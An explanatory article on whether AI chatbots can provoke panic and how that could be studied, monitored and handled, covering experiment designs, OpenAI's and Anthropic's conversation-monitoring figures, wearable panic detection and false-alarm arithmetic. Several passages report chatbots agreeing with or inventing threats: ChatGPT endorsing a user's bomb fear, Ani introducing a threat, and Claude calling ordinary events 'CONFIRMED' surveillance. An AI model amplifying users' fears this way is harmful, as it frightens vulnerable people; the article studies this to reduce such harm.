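They also suggest lower-risk experiments with people who have no mental illness. The safest would compare two replies that clinicians consider acceptable, so nobody would receive a reply expected to do harm. For example, volunteers who had just climbed some stairs could ask a chatbot about their pulse. Half would get only an explanation, and half would get the same explanation followed by an offer to check again. The researchers would record anxiety, the urge to take another reading and how long people stayed in the chat. This would test whether an apparently harmless offer encourages checking.

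People with panic disorder should take part only under clinical supervision and only where they might benefit. Researchers could work with patients who have already agreed to interoceptive exposure. The therapist already brings on panic-like sensations as part of this treatment, so researchers could compare different helpful explanations while the therapist is in the room. Researchers should not add invented threats, false body readings or obstacles to leaving.

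Any such study would need rules that the researchers set before it began:

- **Screening:** A clinician excludes people for whom the procedure would be risky, such as those with heart disease or in a current mental-health crisis.
- **Stopping for one person:** The session ends when the volunteer asks, with full payment and no need to explain. It also ends if their anxiety passes an agreed level, and a clinician assesses any symptom that could be a medical emergency.
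- **Stopping the study:** An independent monitor can halt it, and must do so if more people panic or remain distressed than the researchers had agreed to accept.
- **Follow-up:** Researchers explain everything at the end, then contact volunteers the next day and again after a month to check for lasting worry or changed behaviour.

Studies like these could show which kinds of reply slightly raise or lower anxiety, but not how often a product causes panic attacks. If none of 300 volunteers had an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 attacks among a million users. A company would still have to look for harm after releasing the product.

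## Can it be noticed in live conversations?

Software can sometimes detect that a user is frightened, but panic during a conversation is rare, so most alarms will be false. Determining whether the chatbot caused the fear is harder, and the monitoring figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do not cover it.

### A frightened user and a frightening chatbot

A user who writes that they can't breathe and think they are dying is probably in acute fear, so one message can be enough to notice it. To judge whether the chatbot was responsible, a reviewer has to read the whole conversation and check who mentioned the danger first, whether the chatbot made it sound worse, and whether the fear rose before or after the chatbot's messages.

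| Who raised the danger | What the chatbot did next | User's fear afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Gave a harmless explanation and said when to see a doctor | Fell | The reply helped, or the fear passed by itself |
| The user | Agreed and added frightening details | Rose | The chatbot amplified an existing fear |
| The chatbot, without evidence | Insisted when the user had doubts | Rose | The chatbot caused the fear |
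| The chatbot, with good reason | Advised urgent care | Rose | The warning was justified |

Taka says that he raised the idea of a bomb and that ChatGPT agreed. In Adam Hourican's case, Ani seems to have introduced the threat. A detector that processed only the users' messages would pick up terror in both cases but could not distinguish between them.

Even the full order of events does not prove that a chatbot's reply caused a user's fear to rise. Fear in a panic attack climbs for several minutes, so it may keep rising after a good reply. A company would need to compare the effects of alarming and plain replies on equally anxious people. This is difficult because a chatbot may well give its most alarming replies to people with the worst symptoms.

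Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes outside researchers who matched Claude's behaviour with users' reactions. They found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to seem satisfied when it simply helped. Researchers could use the same method to look for fear, although it would show only correlations.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

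OpenAI's categories do not include acute anxiety or panic. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Panic attacks are probably more common. The monthly rate of 1.6% in the pooled international surveys implies that at least 0.37% of adults have one in a given week. Panic is common enough to count, although the figures are not directly comparable because most of those attacks happen away from any chatbot.

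To make its estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to what good and bad replies look like. Clinicians who scored replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest, since two people who approved half of all replies at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that an update had made replies that fell short of its guides 65% to 80% less common. That estimate measures how well ChatGPT responds to distress, whatever the cause. If ChatGPT frightened someone and then comforted them well, the comforting reply could count as a success.

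OpenAI has some way of detecting distress more broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending conversations with "signs of acute distress" to models that reason before they reply. The weekly percentages OpenAI has published do not include one for such conversations.

Later updates take more of the conversation into account, which attribution would also require. OpenAI had written in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, the changes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm across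 several conversations, and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries cover only these dangers and are meant to reveal risk building up in the user, whereas a summary for attribution would have to record what the chatbot had claimed.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of problem and summarised them. Software then grouped the summaries by similarity so that researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

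The study found severe potential to distort reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. Its definition of vulnerability includes acute distress, major life disruption and impaired judgement, so there is no separate rate for fear.

The study by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to attribution than OpenAI's figures because they coded how the conversations developed. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of conversations, users suspected that someone was watching or following them, and Claude called ordinary events proof of it, with words like "CONFIRMED". These findings suggest that chatbots amplify threats more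 often than they invent them. But a model did the coding from 132 summaries of groups of conversations, so it is too coarse to establish who first raised the danger in any one conversation.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The first filter kept almost 90% of relevant conversations. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, which would exclude someone using Claude to write threats. User feedback would not have revealed the problem either, because conversations with potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-ups than average.

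### Can a watch or ring detect panic?

Wearable devices could in principle detect panic that a user does not mention, but attacks are hard to catch. SMU's *Out-of-the-blue panic attacks aren't without warning* describes a study in which 43 patients with panic disorder wore sensors around the clock for breathing, heart activity and sweating, and pressed a button when an attack began. They had 13 unexpected attacks in 1,960 hours of monitoring, or about one every six days.

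When the researchers averaged the 13 recordings, they found 15 subtle changes during the hour before an attack that were absent from randomly chosen calm periods. The patients had not noticed them, and little more changed in their bodies once the attack began. If the pattern holds, some attacks that seem to follow a chatbot's message may have started building before the message arrived. But a pattern found by averaging 13 attacks may be too faint to recognise in a single one.

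Other researchers have tried to forecast attacks days ahead. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Panic Attack Prediction Using Wearable Devices and Machine Learning*, gave smartwatches to 59 Taiwanese patients with panic disorder. For each day in the test, the models had to predict whether the patient had an attack that week. The best model was right for 81% of the days, but always predicting "no attack" would have been right for 66%. With only the watch and air-quality data, accuracy was 67%. Most of the improvement came from questionnaires about mood, which patients filled in at the end of the week, when they also reported their attacks. The model was therefore partly recognising bad weeks from how people felt afterwards, which is easier than forecasting them.

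A newer study avoided this problem and had much weaker results. Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks*, used data from Oura rings, which track sleep, activity and pulse, to predict whether 39 students would have an attack in the coming week. A single model for everyone did no better than chance. Separate models for each student scored 1.17 times the chance level overall, and for 31 of the 39 they were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The researchers had excluded another 148 students who had attacks, mostly because their records varied too little to train and test a model.

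Differences between people may explain why the single model failed. *Exploration of wearable sensor measures associated with panic attacks* (Kairamkonda, McGinnis and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks tended to follow inactivity in students with panic disorder, but more high-intensity activity and less dreaming sleep in students with depression. These patterns are provisional because the groups had only 16 and 14 students.

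*Panic Attack Prediction for Patients With Panic Disorder via Machine Learning* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy, 99.27%, but that figure has little to do with panic because the study's hospital heart recordings included no observed panic attacks. The model identified whether the variation between a person's heartbeats was unusual for their age. The researchers had calculated the correct answers from that variation and age, then gave the model both, so it mainly had to reproduce their formula.

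### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a true case of a chatbot causing acute fear. Nobody has measured the real rate. A detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations, which would be a good performance. In a million conversations:

- There are 100 true cases, and the detector catches 90.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999.
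- Of the 10,089 flags, 0.9% are correct.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,090 flags, of which 8% would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements and accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

Wearable sensors would make the false-alarm problem worse if they performed as they do in published research. *Wearable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Anxiety* pooled the best results from each study of wearable detectors and found that, on average, the detectors correctly identified 92% of people without anxiety as not anxious. An 8% false-alarm rate would mean about 80,000 false flags in the example above.

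People would have to check the flags. If a company handled 100 million conversations a day and each check took five minutes, the detector with 1% false alarms would require about 10,500 reviewers working eight hours a day, compared with about 1,100 for the better detector.

The same calculation gives much better results for monitoring patients. If a device with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate had checked each of the 1,960 hours in the 43-patient study, it would have given about 12 true alarms and 19 false ones. A device for people who have frequent attacks and want a warning is therefore far more realistic than a detector for everybody, though it would detect only the fear, not its cause.

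Detectors produce false alarms even for epileptic seizures, which have a clearer bodily signature than acute anxiety or panic. In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a device detected 90.5% of seizures in suitable patients, but a typical patient still had about one false alarm a day. Fewer than half of the patients were suitable, because the others' hearts did not respond to seizures in the required way.

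### Horror stories and therapy

False alarms would occur mostly in conversations that express fear for legitimate reasons. A horror role-play may include threats, pursuit and a character who cannot breathe. A person using a chatbot for support may describe last week's panic attack in detail, or write about frightening sensations as part of exposure therapy. If such conversations made up 2% of the total and a detector flagged half of them, they would account for the entire 1% false-alarm rate.

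Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

The start of a conversation often shows whether the user asked for a frightening story, and verb tense can show whether a user is remembering a panic attack or having one. But a detector should not ignore everything that looks like fiction. Luke Nicholls suggested that a model may start treating a user's life as a plot. If so, its messages during a real crisis would read like a thriller. A better clue is whether the user still treats the story as fiction. If the user steps out of character to ask whether the killers in the story are real, or asks the chatbot to stop, that is a strong reason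 to end the scene.

### People who panic and leave

Some of the most frightened people may write nothing. In *Vagal control of the heart decreases during increasing imminence of interoceptive threat*, 33 patients reported a panic attack during a test that exposed them to a feared situation, and 16 of them were among the "active avoiders", who cut the test short. A chatbot user can escape more easily, by closing the app. If half of the users who panicked left without mentioning it, a detector that relies on their words and catches 90% of the cases they mention would catch 45% of all cases.

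A user suddenly leaving a chat is poor evidence of panic by itself, because most people end chats without saying goodbye. A company could compare how often users leave right after alarming replies with how often they leave right after plain replies to similar questions. If they leave more often after alarming replies, that would justify a closer look, although some would have left because they were annoyed or had sensibly gone to see a doctor.

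Users who stay in the conversation may also go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues point out that conversations about panic rarely contain the explicit crisis language that safety systems handle most predictably. In their records, a conversation could end while the symptoms continued, so a calm last message does not mean the attack is over.

### The cost to privacy

Determining whether a chatbot provoked a user's panic requires more reading than checking for distress, because the reviewer needs the chatbot's messages and everything that led up to them. This reading can intrude on users' privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would tell few others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages, and a woman who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

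Summaries like those in Anthropic's study reveal less about users, but the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next and found that the summaries were not always faithful to the originals. A body sensor is more intrusive in another way, because it also reveals sleep, exercise and illness, and the wearer cannot choose what to leave out. Oh and colleagues recommend explicit consent, encryption and training methods that keep recordings where they were made. These precautions matter even more here, because anyone who wanted to provoke fear could use a record of what frightens each user.

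A button for reporting a frightening reply would intrude far less on privacy. The user would choose what to send, and the company would know which message had caused the problem. Users could also report the experience while it was fresh. *Assessing Panic* reports that patients later recalled more symptoms than they had recorded at the time, particularly a fear of going crazy. A button would miss people who were too frightened to press it, so it could supplement other methods but not replace them.

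### What should follow a flag

Because most flags are false, the response has to be harmless to someone who is calm. If a dramatic crisis message helped all 90 people in the true cases above but set off panic in more than 0.9% of the 9,999 others who saw it, it would cause more attacks than it relieved. No experiment has measured how often crisis messages set off panic. But if even Schmidt and Telch's list of harmless sensations could unsettle fearful students, a sudden warning that the user may be in crisis could plausibly alarm someone who already fears for their life.

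OpenAI has published a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply says plainly that this is impossible, which is better than agreeing, and suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. But it runs to more than 300 words under several headings, which someone in acute panic might struggle to read. It also ends by asking which part feels most frightening. That question directs the user's attention back to the fear and gives them a reason to stay in the chat.

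A shorter reply would probably serve a frightened user better. It could acknowledge the fear, give one true and harmless explanation if there is one, and name the symptoms that need urgent medical help. If the chatbot had invented the danger, it should say so and withdraw the claim. The five patients who realised that their racing heartbeat was false did not become more anxious, which is slight evidence that a correction could help. The reply should also contain no question or hint of more to come, so that the user feels free to leave, and the screen should still show how to reach a person.

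Anyone brought in to help a panicking user has to be available quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult for OpenAI to alert about a serious self-harm concern. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages them to reach out to that person themselves. Trained staff then review the case, and according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. Human review makes sense before sending such a sensitive alert, but most panic attacks would be over by the time it finished. For panic, a button that lets the user call a chosen friend would be faster and would not require anyone to read the chat. Users should also be able to call emergency services with one tap, since their symptoms might not be panic.

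The company should then check on the user and examine the model. If staff only direct the user to a crisis line, the next person may receive the same message. Staff could rerun the conversation many times, without the user, to see how often the model produces the alarming reply, and check whether an earlier version does the same.

A detector that is nearly useless for identifying individuals can still help with this comparison. Suppose a new version of the model doubles the true cases from 100 to 200 per million conversations. Flags per million would rise from 10,089 to about 10,178, which could easily be chance. Over 100 million conversations with each version, the new one would produce about 8,900 more flags, roughly six times the variation expected from chance. If the two versions had similar users and the detector had the same false alarm rate with both, the company would have good evidence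 that the update was frightening more people, even though more than 98% of the individual flags were wrong.
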